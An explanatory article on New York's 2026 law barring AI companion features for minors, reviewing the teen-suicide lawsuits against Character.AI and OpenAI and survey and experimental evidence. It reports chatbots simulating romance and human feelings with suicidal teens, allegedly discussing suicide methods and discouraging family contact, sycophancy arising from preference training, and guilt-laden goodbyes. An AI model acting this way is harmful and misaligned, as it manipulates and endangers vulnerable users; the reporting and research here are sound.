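# New York's 2026 law restricting AI companion features for minors

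## What the law does and what an AI companion is

Article 48 of New York's General Business Law limits how AI chatbots may behave toward people under 18. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Teenagers may still use chatbots, but the companies providing them must withhold a list of features from minors. Many of these features make a program seem like a friend, such as claiming to have feelings, flattering the user, and recalling personal matters from earlier conversations. Lawmakers passed the bill in June after reports of suicides and other harms, according to Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids*.

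### The law in brief

The law applies to the "operator", the person or business that provides a chatbot to a user. Under section 1801 of the enacted text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), an operator may provide "unsafe AI companion features" to a user in New York only if it does not actually know that the user is a minor and has used an approved method to determine that the user is not one. Such methods are called age assurance, and they range from inspecting an identity document to estimating age from a face.

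When someone in Buffalo opens a chatbot in January, Article 48 lets the operator offer flattery, simulated romance or any other listed feature only if it has checked that the user is an adult. The features must stay off for a 16-year-old, and also for a 45-year-old whose age the operator has never checked. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary aimed at businesses, summarizes the rule as "every user gets the child's version until proven an adult".

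An operator that turns the restricted features off for everyone in New York has no obvious need to check anyone's age, because it provides nothing that Section 1801 forbids. It is unclear whether a popular chatbot would still be worth using without those features. Some press accounts make the age check sound like a separate duty. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, told Newsday's readers that companies must verify a user's age from January 1.

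The list has twelve categories, (a) to (l), ranging from outputs that suggest the chatbot is human to outputs that promote suicide or describe sexually explicit conduct. A few kinds of chatbot are exempt, such as customer-service bots that cannot talk about anything else. The state attorney general enforces the law and can ask a court for up to $25,000 per violation, among other remedies. Article 48 itself does not give injured users or their families a right to sue.

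### Companions and general-purpose chatbots

Character.AI and Replika are the standard examples of products sold as companions. On Character.AI, users talk to invented characters, many of them written by other users, such as a detective, an anime villain or an attentive boyfriend. Replika gives each user a single companion to name and design, which can act as a friend or a romantic partner. In a 2025 announcement reproduced in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, Hochul's office said such systems may remember personal details and adapt their personality to the user's preferences.

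New York already had a law on AI companions, Article 47, which took effect on November 5, 2025. It defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue.

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini discuss any subject, and their makers promote them as help with work, study or everyday questions. *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations*, a guide by the law firm Metaverse Law, similarly distinguishes task-oriented chatbots from those that may simulate friendship or emotional support.

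That line is much clearer in marketing than in use. Yanes cites a June 2026 study by the research organization RAND, in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 said they had turned to chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The question named ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI alongside Character.AI, so the figure does not separate the use of companions from the use of ordinary assistants. The wording suggests that the researchers saw little point in asking about companions alone.

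Convenience is probably a large part of why teenagers confide in a homework tool. The chatbot a student uses for chemistry is free, is available at midnight and doesn't show shock. It is also good at this kind of conversation because its training text includes a vast amount of people talking about their troubles. A student can go from asking about a poem to asking about a friend who has stopped replying without opening a new app or deciding to look for a companion. Character.AI and Replika, by contrast, offer a conversation partner with a name, a history and apparent feelings of its own. Some teenagers want that for role-play, practice at talking to people or company.

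Article 48 applies to products however they are labeled. It defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which describes ChatGPT as well as Replika. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a blog post that works closely from the bill, found no ruling or regulation that applied the definition to a particular product, so this reading is untested in court, though it is hard to see another.

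### Persona, memory and sycophancy

Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet in which the children's advocacy group backed an earlier version of the bill, lists personification, emotional engagement and user data as the things that make a chatbot feel like company. Three pieces of engineering underlie these, and an operator can remove some of them far more easily than others.

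A chatbot's persona is built on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. After its first round of training, the model has no settled character and will continue any kind of text, from a love letter to a tax form. Developers then train it on sample conversations and on judgments of its answers until it has a default manner, which for most assistants is polite and helpful. The operator then adds written instructions before the conversation, usually hidden from the user.

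The same model can act as a companion or a maths tutor, depending on the instructions it is given. If the instructions describe Maya, who is 19, plays bass and has missed the user all day, the model will answer "hi" with something about how long the day felt. With instructions for a maths tutor, it will instead ask which problem the student is stuck on.

Users can also instruct a model to play a companion. A teenager can ask a general-purpose assistant to act as his girlfriend, and it may well do so unless its training or a filter prevents it. An operator can delete its own companion character in an afternoon, but it also has to make the model refuse to play the companions that users invent, which takes longer and works less reliably.

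An AI companion usually remembers past conversations through ordinary software around the model, which saves notes or transcripts, picks out those that look relevant, and adds them to the text the model processes before it replies. The conversations don't change the model itself. Brinsa cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a candy bar with peanuts in it. The chatbot can give a warning based on the allergy only if the software has added the previous day's note to the model's input. Article 48 may forbid adding that note, since it restricts the use of health and personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session.

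The memory provision covers only the use of saved information, so an operator could store the note about the allergy and still comply, provided the software never drew on it for that user. Hochul conflated saving information with using it at the signing. She said, "No longer will chatbots be allowed to keep sensitive information" about a minor's health, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Memory is also the easiest of the three to switch off because it sits in separate software.

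Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user even when that is inaccurate or against the user's interest. It is the hard feature to restrict because it can arise without anyone programming it in. In a common form of training, people compare two answers to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A second program learns to predict their picks, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that this program scores highly. If people pick agreeable answers even slightly more often than the quality of those answers justifies, this training makes the chatbot more likely to agree.

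If a girl tells an AI companion that all her friends secretly hate her, a reply that takes her side against them feels kind and is likely to win her approval. Asking what happened may be better for her but less welcome. Over a very large number of such choices, taking the user's side can become the companion's usual response.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the chatbot had started to praise almost anything users told it. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signals that had been limiting the flattery.

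OpenAI could fix its problem by going back to an older version because a single update had made the sycophancy much worse. Milder sycophancy is spread through the numbers that make up the model, so engineers can't delete it like a file. Developers can reduce the tendency by instructing a chatbot not to flatter and by training against it, but neither method eliminates it. This matters because Article 48 bans flattery or sycophancy as a separate category, and the definition covers features that produce it "at any point" in an interaction.

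### How a New York bill becomes law

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill as S9051 on January 27, 2026, and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the Assembly version, A10379. In New York, the letter before a bill's number shows its house, S for the Senate and A for the Assembly, and most serious proposals have a version in each. Each time a sponsor amends a bill, the legislature reprints it with a new letter at the end, so S9051 became S9051-A and then S9051-B. Each version is called a "print". The two houses letter their prints separately, so the final Senate print is a B and the matching Assembly print is a C.

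The first print of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) treated it as an unsafe feature for a chatbot to describe itself using "I", "my" and "me". The enacted print has no such rule. Fact sheets and news stories about the bill from the spring of 2026 may describe an earlier print, which can differ a great deal from the enacted one.

Both houses must pass the same text. The state constitution requires the final printed bill to be on members' desks for three legislative days before a vote, unless the governor waives the wait. The timing fits that rule, since FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Prohibits artificial intelligence companions from using features which are considered unsafe* (2026), dates the last amendment to Monday, June 1, and the Senate voted that Thursday. The Assembly passed the bill on Friday, June 5, with no votes against, according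 to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026).

After both houses pass a bill, it becomes law only if the governor signs it or lets a time limit run out, or if both houses override a veto by a two-thirds vote. The time limit starts only when the legislature delivers the bill to the governor. By custom, legislative leaders consult the governor's office and spread deliveries over the rest of the year, so a bill that passes in June can easily wait until autumn or winter.

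The governor's staff often use the wait to negotiate changes to a bill. Legislative leaders can agree to make those changes in a second, shorter bill, called a chapter amendment, which they usually pass early in the next year's session. The text a governor signs may therefore change later. WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025) describes Hochul spending the last weeks of 2025 on such agreements, in a round of signings that included safety rules for developers of new AI models.

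When S9051-B was signed, it became chapter 368 of 2026. Chapter numbers count the year's new laws in order. The bill's last section sets an effective date of January 1, 2027, though a chapter amendment could change it. LaCasse gives the same date, as does the Associated Press story in ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Bot Mutiny found one news report that gives June 1, 2027, and could not reconcile it with the bill.

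The attorney general enforces the law. New Yorkers elect the attorney general separately from the governor, and the two can differ over priorities even when they belong to the same party. The Common Sense Media fact sheet credits Attorney General Letitia James as a partner in writing the bill. The attorney general can also write regulations under Article 48, including ones that ban further companion-like design features.

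## 2024 to 2026: the deaths and lawsuits that supporters cited

In her news release on the signing, Hochul spoke of "too many tragic incidents", a phrase Yanes quotes without linking it to a specific case. At the ceremony, LaCasse reports, Hochul shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after prolonged use of a chatbot. Hochul said the boy had never told his parents what he intended, "but he had spoken to a chatbot about it", and that the chatbot had actively encouraged him.

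LaCasse does not name the boy or the chatbot. The details fit Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, whose parents are suing OpenAI. His mother is the most likely writer of the letter, but this is an inference.

Other supporters of the bill named the people they had in mind. Bores cited Adam Raine on the day the Assembly passed the bill, according to Bloomberg Government. Common Sense Media's fact sheet pointed legislators to the stories of "Sewell, Adam, Juliana, and Sam". The first three are almost certainly Sewell Setzer III, Adam Raine and Juliana Peralta, whose families all filed lawsuits. The group gave no surname, age or product for Sam, so that case cannot be identified.

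Sewell lived in Florida, Adam in California and Juliana in Colorado. Article 48 protects users in New York, so it would not have covered any of them. Supporters cited the cases as evidence of how chatbots can harm children anywhere.

Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour.

### Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta

Sewell Setzer, 14, died in February 2024 after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. *Teen Suicides, Deepfake Nudes Raise Questions About California's New AI Law* (Tian, 2026) calls her case the first wrongful death suit over AI. She also sued Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology.

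Garcia alleges that Character.AI held her son's attention by imitating a relationship. In her complaint, she accuses the company of programming its chatbots to pass as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. In September 2025 she told a US Senate committee that Sewell "spent his last months being manipulated and sexually groomed by chatbots", as quoted in Route Fifty's *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm* (2026).

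Tian quotes the last message Sewell received as "Come home to me as soon as possible, my love." The Star's *California enacts first US law requiring AI chatbot safety measures* (2025) reports that, according to the lawsuit, he died seconds later. The wording comes from the chat log, but its meaning is open to argument. His family takes it as encouragement to die. Read alone, it is a line of romantic role-play that doesn't mention death, and a language model could easily produce it as the next line of a love story. That is a weak defense for the company, because much of Garcia's objection is that the product would continue a love story with a suicidal 14-year-old.

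In an earlier exchange, the character had told Sewell not to hurt himself and that it would die if it lost him. Any safety team would want the character to discourage self-harm, but by saying it would die without him, it claimed a human emotion, which Article 48 forbids.

Character.AI expressed condolences and announced new safety measures. It also said that Sewell had rewritten some of the chatbot's replies to make them explicit, which the product allowed. In court it argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The judge rejected that argument at an early stage and let most of the claims go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the decision did not establish what had happened to Sewell.

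If he had opened the same app in New York in 2027, the law would have banned several of its features. It forbids chatbots from claiming a romantic or professional relationship with a minor, claiming human feelings, or producing sexually explicit content. Little of the product that Garcia describes would remain without those features. Character.AI went further on its own in November 2025, when it stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

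Juliana Peralta died in November 2023, three months before Sewell, but her family did not sue until September 2025. She was 13, and Tian writes that she had formed an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. Her family alleges that she told a character called Hero about her suicidal thoughts, and that the app neither directed her to help nor alerted an adult. They also allege that other characters drew her into sexual conversations.

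Article 48 would cover the sexual content, and probably the attachment too, if Hero claimed to be her friend or to care about her. But a chatbot with none of the features Article 48 restricts could still respond badly to a child who says she wants to die. New York addresses the missing referral in Article 47, the earlier companion law, which requires operators to refer users in crisis to help.

### The January 2026 settlements

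In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and others from Colorado, New York and Texas. The Colorado cases appear to have included the Peralta family's. The companies did not disclose the terms.

Gonzalez introduced her bill within weeks, and her committee approved it on February 25. The committee's announcement, *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (New York State Senate, 2026), mentions the settlements and describes minors using the companies' chatbots "in seemingly dangerous, and in some instances fatal, ways". It names no child and doesn't mention that one of the suits came from New York.

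The settlements are weak evidence about whether the chatbots caused the deaths, because a company can settle without admitting fault and without a jury deciding what happened. Character.AI and Google had good reasons to settle even if they expected to win, since a trial would have put their internal documents and a grieving mother in front of a jury. Garcia also had reason to avoid years of appeals on an untested legal theory.

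The settlements also ended the best chance of getting early sworn testimony about how Character.AI designed its characters and what it knew about the children using them. Garcia's case, the oldest of its kind, had already survived a motion to dismiss, but it settled before a trial could produce that testimony, and New York's legislators wrote their bill without it.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine's case matters most for the scope of Article 48 because he used ChatGPT, which a law limited to products sold as companions would not have covered. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, say he began using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for help with "challenging schoolwork". He died on April 11, 2025.

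His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26, 2025, according to a press release from their lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2025). In the original *Complaint*, they bring claims for defective design, failure to warn and negligence, the same claims people bring over a dangerous car or drug. Both these claims and Article 48 are based on the view that a company designs its chatbot's manner and could design it differently.

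The Raines allege that over several months ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant and drew Adam away from his family. ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* quotes one of its messages to him from the complaint: "And I'm still here. Still listening. Still your friend". According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they also allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and offered to help him write a note. Their amended complaint alleges that OpenAI had loosened its rules before Adam's death, so that ChatGPT was supposed to keep conversations about self-harm going without encouraging self-harm.

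OpenAI first expressed sympathy and acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. In its formal answer, filed in November 2025, the company called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chat history shows it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited bypassing its safety measures.

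Both sides could be right about the referrals. A chatbot can give a crisis number in one reply and present itself as the only friend who understands in the next. If OpenAI's figure is correct, ChatGPT was already doing much of what a referral law requires, and Adam still died. The company's defense is therefore a fairly good argument for Article 48, which restricts simulated friendship as well as harmful advice.

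OpenAI's terms-of-use argument, which relied on a rule that a teenager could ignore by clicking through a screen, would be weaker under the new law. The law would have required an operator that never checked Adam's age to withhold the restricted features from him.

### The numbers in the Raine complaint

Press accounts give different figures for how often Adam and ChatGPT mentioned suicide. The complaint counts 213 mentions by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, "six times more", as reproduced in Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. *As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action* (Gioino, 2026), published in Fortune, says the lawsuit alleges twelve times the rate. Maria Raine told Darrow she recalled "250-270" mentions by her son, in *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*. OpenAI has to answer the complaint's version in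 court, and that version is consistent, since 1,275 is almost exactly six times 213.

The complaint counts mentions of suicide, so that ratio doesn't show how often ChatGPT raised the subject, though Gioino's phrase "brought up" suggests that it kept doing so. A chatbot usually writes far more than the person typing to it. If Adam used the word once and ChatGPT used it six times in a long reply, the ratio would be six to one even though he had raised the subject. Messages urging him to get help would also add to ChatGPT's total, because the name of the national crisis line contains the word "suicide". If the count includes the hundred or more referrals that OpenAI describes, they could account for a noticeable share of the 1,275.

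The content of the replies matters more than the count, but the public has seen only part of it. The Raines quote the messages that help their case. OpenAI says the full history supports its own account, but it filed the transcripts under seal. The quoted messages are probably accurate, since OpenAI has the originals and would gain much by exposing an invented one, but outsiders can't tell how typical they are.

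The complaint's figures from OpenAI's monitoring software may be more damaging. The software scored messages for self-harm during the conversations and flagged 377 of them, including 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. OpenAI therefore had an automatic, though often uncertain, signal that something was wrong. The Raines object that the conversations continued anyway.

A complete transcript would show what Adam and ChatGPT wrote and when, but it would not settle whether ChatGPT caused his death. That depends on what would have happened if ChatGPT had answered differently. A distressed teenager may also talk to a chatbot more because he is already getting worse. If OpenAI describes Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts correctly, they make it harder to blame the chatbot alone. ChatGPT could still have contributed, because a chatbot that flatters its users and is always available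 may do the most harm to someone already at risk. Under California law, a defendant's conduct generally must be a substantial factor in the harm, but it need not be the only cause.

If the complaint is accurate, much of New York's list applies to this case. ChatGPT called itself Adam's friend. It allegedly validated his darkest thoughts, drew on what he had told it before, discouraged him from confiding in his family and promoted suicide. OpenAI could easily have switched off memory. Stopping ChatGPT from encouraging suicide was harder, because OpenAI was already trying to do so and said its safeguards could weaken in longer conversations. A legal ban gives a company a stronger reason to fix that problem but doesn't provide a technical solution.

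Besides damages, the Raines are seeking a court order that would go further than New York's law. ABC7 Chicago reports that it would require age verification for every ChatGPT user, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations that mention self-harm, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Article 48 doesn't require age checks for every user, and its list of banned features doesn't require a chatbot to end a conversation. OpenAI has since introduced controls that let parents link their accounts to their teenager's, according to Fortune (2025).

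### Other suits against OpenAI

In February 2026, a California court coordinated the Raines' case with other suits against OpenAI, twelve in all, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). One judge now manages the questions the suits share, such as which documents OpenAI must hand over. As of December 1, 2026, the families did not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

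Common Sense Media's fact sheet also cites seven suits against OpenAI under the label "AI Delusional Disorder". Most concern adults, so they are less relevant to a law about minors. The exception is the case of Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old from Georgia who died in 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT answered his questions about suicide instead of protecting him. The court's coordination order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists his case alongside the Raines'. The Article 48 provision that most clearly applies to his case is the ban on promoting suicide, but a court might have to decide whether answering a question counts as promotion.

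The adult cases are still somewhat relevant to the law because adults who haven't completed an age check also get the restricted version. But they can regain every feature by passing the check, however vulnerable they are.

Another family sued two weeks before Hochul signed the bill. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died after about three months of conversations with ChatGPT. His father's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), say that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. They allege that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical discussions that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom. His father told KQED that "eudaimonia", the ancient Greek idea of a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

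New York's supporters had not based their case on Mathias, and his death is the hardest of these to match to their list. The lawyers' summary doesn't describe a chatbot girlfriend or suggest that ChatGPT pretended to be human. If ChatGPT told him that death was freedom, the ban on promoting suicide would apply. But a 15-year-old can find the idea that life is mostly suffering in Schopenhauer or an introduction to Buddhism, and a chatbot that refused to discuss it would be a poor tutor. If the family is right, the trouble built up over many conversations, and any single reply might have looked like a good answer to a clever student.

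Much of what the public knows about these deaths comes from a small group of lawyers. Tech Justice Law helped bring the first suits against Character.AI, as well as the Raines' suit and the Habib suit. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that it had also filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California before eight states brought their own suits in October 2026. Such specialization is ordinary in product liability and doesn't make the allegations false, but it does mean that the cases reached legislators already framed as design failures by lawyers who needed that framing to win in court.

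## 2025 and 2026: what surveys and experiments found about teenagers and chatbots

The lawsuits involve a small number of children, so supporters of Article 48 also needed evidence about teenagers in general. They relied mainly on a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, which found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion. Common Sense Media included this finding in its fact sheet for legislators.

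### The 72% figure

NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025, a sample meant to represent the country. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports that 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one every day.

The teenagers first read a definition of AI companions as "digital friends or characters" for conversations that feel personal. The examples were Character.AI and Replika, but ChatGPT or Claude could also count if someone used them as companions. One of the listed activities was chatting about "your day, interests, or anything on your mind", so a 15-year-old who had once asked ChatGPT a question about superheroes could reasonably have reported using an AI companion.

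A Pew Research Center survey gives some reason to think that the definition was too loose. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,458 teenagers of the same ages that autumn and found that 64% used chatbots of any kind. Companions are a kind of chatbot, so they can't have more users than chatbots as a whole. Chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap, so some teenagers must have understood the two questions differently.

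In both surveys, 12% of teenagers said they used the technology for emotional support. That figure is probably a better guide than the 72% to how many were confiding in a chatbot in 2025.

Common Sense Media has not always made this distinction. In a November announcement, it wrote that "three in four teens use AI for companionship" (Common Sense Media, 2025), which describes teens who had tried a companion even once as if they used one regularly. The fact sheet for legislators also reported that a third of teens felt uncomfortable with chatbot behavior, but the survey's figure was 34% of companion users, or about 24% of all teenagers.

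Even without these slips, the survey measured use, not harm. The most common reasons for using companions were entertainment (30% of users) and curiosity about the technology (28%). Two-thirds of all respondents found the conversations less satisfying than talking to friends, and 80% of users spent more time with friends than with companions. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) nevertheless quoted the group's founder, James Steyer, describing a generation that was replacing human contact. In the group's own data, that description fit only a small minority, such as the 6% of users who spent more time with companions than with friends.

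Robb and Mann's better argument is that when so many teenagers use a product, even a low rate of harm affects a lot of them. The United States has roughly 21 million people aged 13 to 17. If 72% of them have tried a companion and one in a thousand of those users is seriously harmed by it, about 15,000 teenagers are affected. But a survey of 1,060 people can't establish whether the rate is one in a thousand or one in a million.

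### How many young people confide in chatbots

RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of young people had turned to chatbots when distressed, based on a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people. Almost the same share, 19.8%, had received counseling from a mental health professional. In a similar RAND survey a year earlier, 13.1% had turned to chatbots. This is good evidence of growth, since the same organization ran both surveys.

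The figure for minors is lower than 19.2%, because young adults used chatbots this way more often. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that the odds were 3.65 times as high for people aged 18 to 21 as for those aged 12 to 14. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 10% of the younger group had asked a chatbot for help, about 29% of the older group would have done so.

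Later surveys found higher numbers. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports on a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. The Jed Foundation's *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026) reports that more than half of students use AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed. The suicide-prevention charity released it the day before Hochul signed the bill.

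| Survey | Dates | Respondents | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | April–May 2025 | Ages 13–17 | Companions for emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues | September–October 2025 | Ages 13–17 | Chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues | November 2025 | Ages 12–21 | Chatbots for advice or help when distressed | 19.2% |
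| Common Sense Media | March 2026 | Ages 9–17 | AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | 37% of AI users, about 32% of all |
| The Jed Foundation | October 2025–April 2026 | Middle and high school students | AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed | More than half |

The table doesn't show a rise from 12% to more than half in a year, because the questions get broader further down and the last sample doesn't represent the country. According to The Jed Foundation (2026), the 5,500 students in that sample came from 21 schools and districts enrolled with the foundation.

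A broad survey question also counts some mild cases. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a 15-year-old in Texas who was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether his grades would be fine. His conversation has little in common with those in the lawsuits. Two other surveys found rates in the middle of the range. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a Rithm Project survey in which 18% of teenagers used AI for personal and relational support. Education Week (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey by the child-safety group Thorn, 29% had turned to a chatbot for guidance on a sensitive or intimate topic.

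The most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13, yet 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds have used one, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Asking users to state their age evidently keeps few children out, which supports Article 48's requirement of a real age check.

The same survey gives little sign that most teenagers are hooked. Only 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot", and 4% of the young people surveyed named ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live without. But in the March survey, 42% of children who used AI daily said going a month without it would be hard. That question covered every kind of AI, including homework help and search summaries, so the answers are weak evidence of emotional attachment.

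### Loneliness and distress

Children who use AI more are lonelier on average. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. The Jed Foundation found that students who turned to AI when in distress reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts.

Neither result shows that chatbots caused the trouble, because children who are already struggling may turn to them more. Kayla Anderson, who leads research at the Jed Foundation, told NPR that the data could not distinguish between the two explanations.

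There is fairly good evidence that distress leads some young people to chatbots. In RAND's survey, people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had nearly twice the odds of having asked a chatbot for mental health advice. The Jed Foundation reports that in a separate national survey of more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, 12% had used generative AI for their mental health, and 65% said they turned to it because they had no one they trusted to confide in.

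Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest that children with worse mental health seek out AI and that using it may then make their problems worse. Researchers could test this by following the same children for several years. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its AI survey, but with new children each time, so it will show trends in the population but not how individual children change.

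### Tests with pretend teenagers

Surveys depend on what teenagers notice and are willing to report. In 2025, Common Sense Media also had testers pose as teenagers on three companion apps, Character.AI, Nomi and Replika, and record the replies. Robb and Mann write that the apps easily produced sexual material, offensive stereotypes and dangerous advice, and that one companion supplied a recipe for napalm. Article 48 would cover the sexual material but has no category that covers the napalm recipe.

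Their tests show that a chatbot can produce the material, but their summary doesn't give the number of conversations or the share that went wrong, so it's unclear how often an ordinary 14-year-old would come across it. Children's own reports give a rough idea. In the March 2026 survey, 17% of chatbot users aged 9 to 17 said a chatbot had said or shown them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of them told a trusted adult.

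For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They then sent the same 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's API, its interface for software developers, and judged 53% of 1,200 responses harmful. They had written the prompts to seek out harmful material, so the 53% doesn't describe typical conversations. The API may also lack some of the protections in the ChatGPT app.

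In November 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab published a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. These general-purpose chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but they still consistently failed to recognize and respond properly to other mental health conditions that affect young people.

Article 48 would do little about that failure. A chatbot can miss the signs of an eating disorder and give polite diet tips without flattering the user or claiming to be a friend. The ban on promoting or facilitating disordered eating might apply to the tips, but nothing in the list requires a chatbot to detect that a child is ill. The companies have released newer models since these 2025 tests, so the results may not describe the responses a teenager would get today.

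### Experiments on human-like manner, flattery and goodbyes

To learn whether a feature changes what people do, researchers need to randomly give it to some users and not others. Most researchers who have done this recruited adults.

*I Am Here for You* (2025), a study by Kim, Xie and Yang, asked 284 children aged 11 to 15 and their parents to read two versions of a chatbot's replies to an everyday social problem. In one version, the chatbot wrote warmly in the first person and promised to be there. In the other, it said plainly that it was not human and gave only information. The children more often preferred the warm version and rated it more trustworthy and emotionally close, but they found the two about equally helpful. Children who preferred the warm version tended to have weaker relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety.

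This study is some of the most relevant evidence for Article 48, since the difference between the two versions is roughly the change the law requires. It suggests that removing the simulated friendship would make a chatbot less appealing to the children most likely to become attached, without making it much less useful. But the children only read transcripts, so the study can't show how months of real conversation would affect them.

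In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive voice. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. Participants chose how much to use it beyond a short daily minimum, so this finding, like the surveys, doesn't show that heavier use caused these differences.

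The trial assigned people to voice or text at random. Both voices at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text did, though the advantage shrank with heavy use. If sounding human were harmful in itself, the expressive voice should have had the worst results. The participants weren't teenagers, and a voice is only one part of seeming human, but the trial counts against the simplest version of the theory behind the ban.

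The evidence on sycophancy is stronger. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with about 1,600 adults, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got the flattering version became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

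That last finding makes satisfaction ratings hard to interpret. In RAND's survey, 92% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice called it somewhat or very helpful. RAND's researchers warn that this may reflect the chatbots' flattery rather than the quality of their advice.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined how six companion apps replied to 1,200 goodbyes from users. More than a third of the replies used guilt, hints of something the user would miss, or similar pressure. In experiments with 3,300 adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though from a low baseline, since most people write almost nothing after saying goodbye. Participants stayed more out of curiosity and anger than enjoyment, so the extra messages are poor evidence that they wanted to stay.

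### Evidence of benefit

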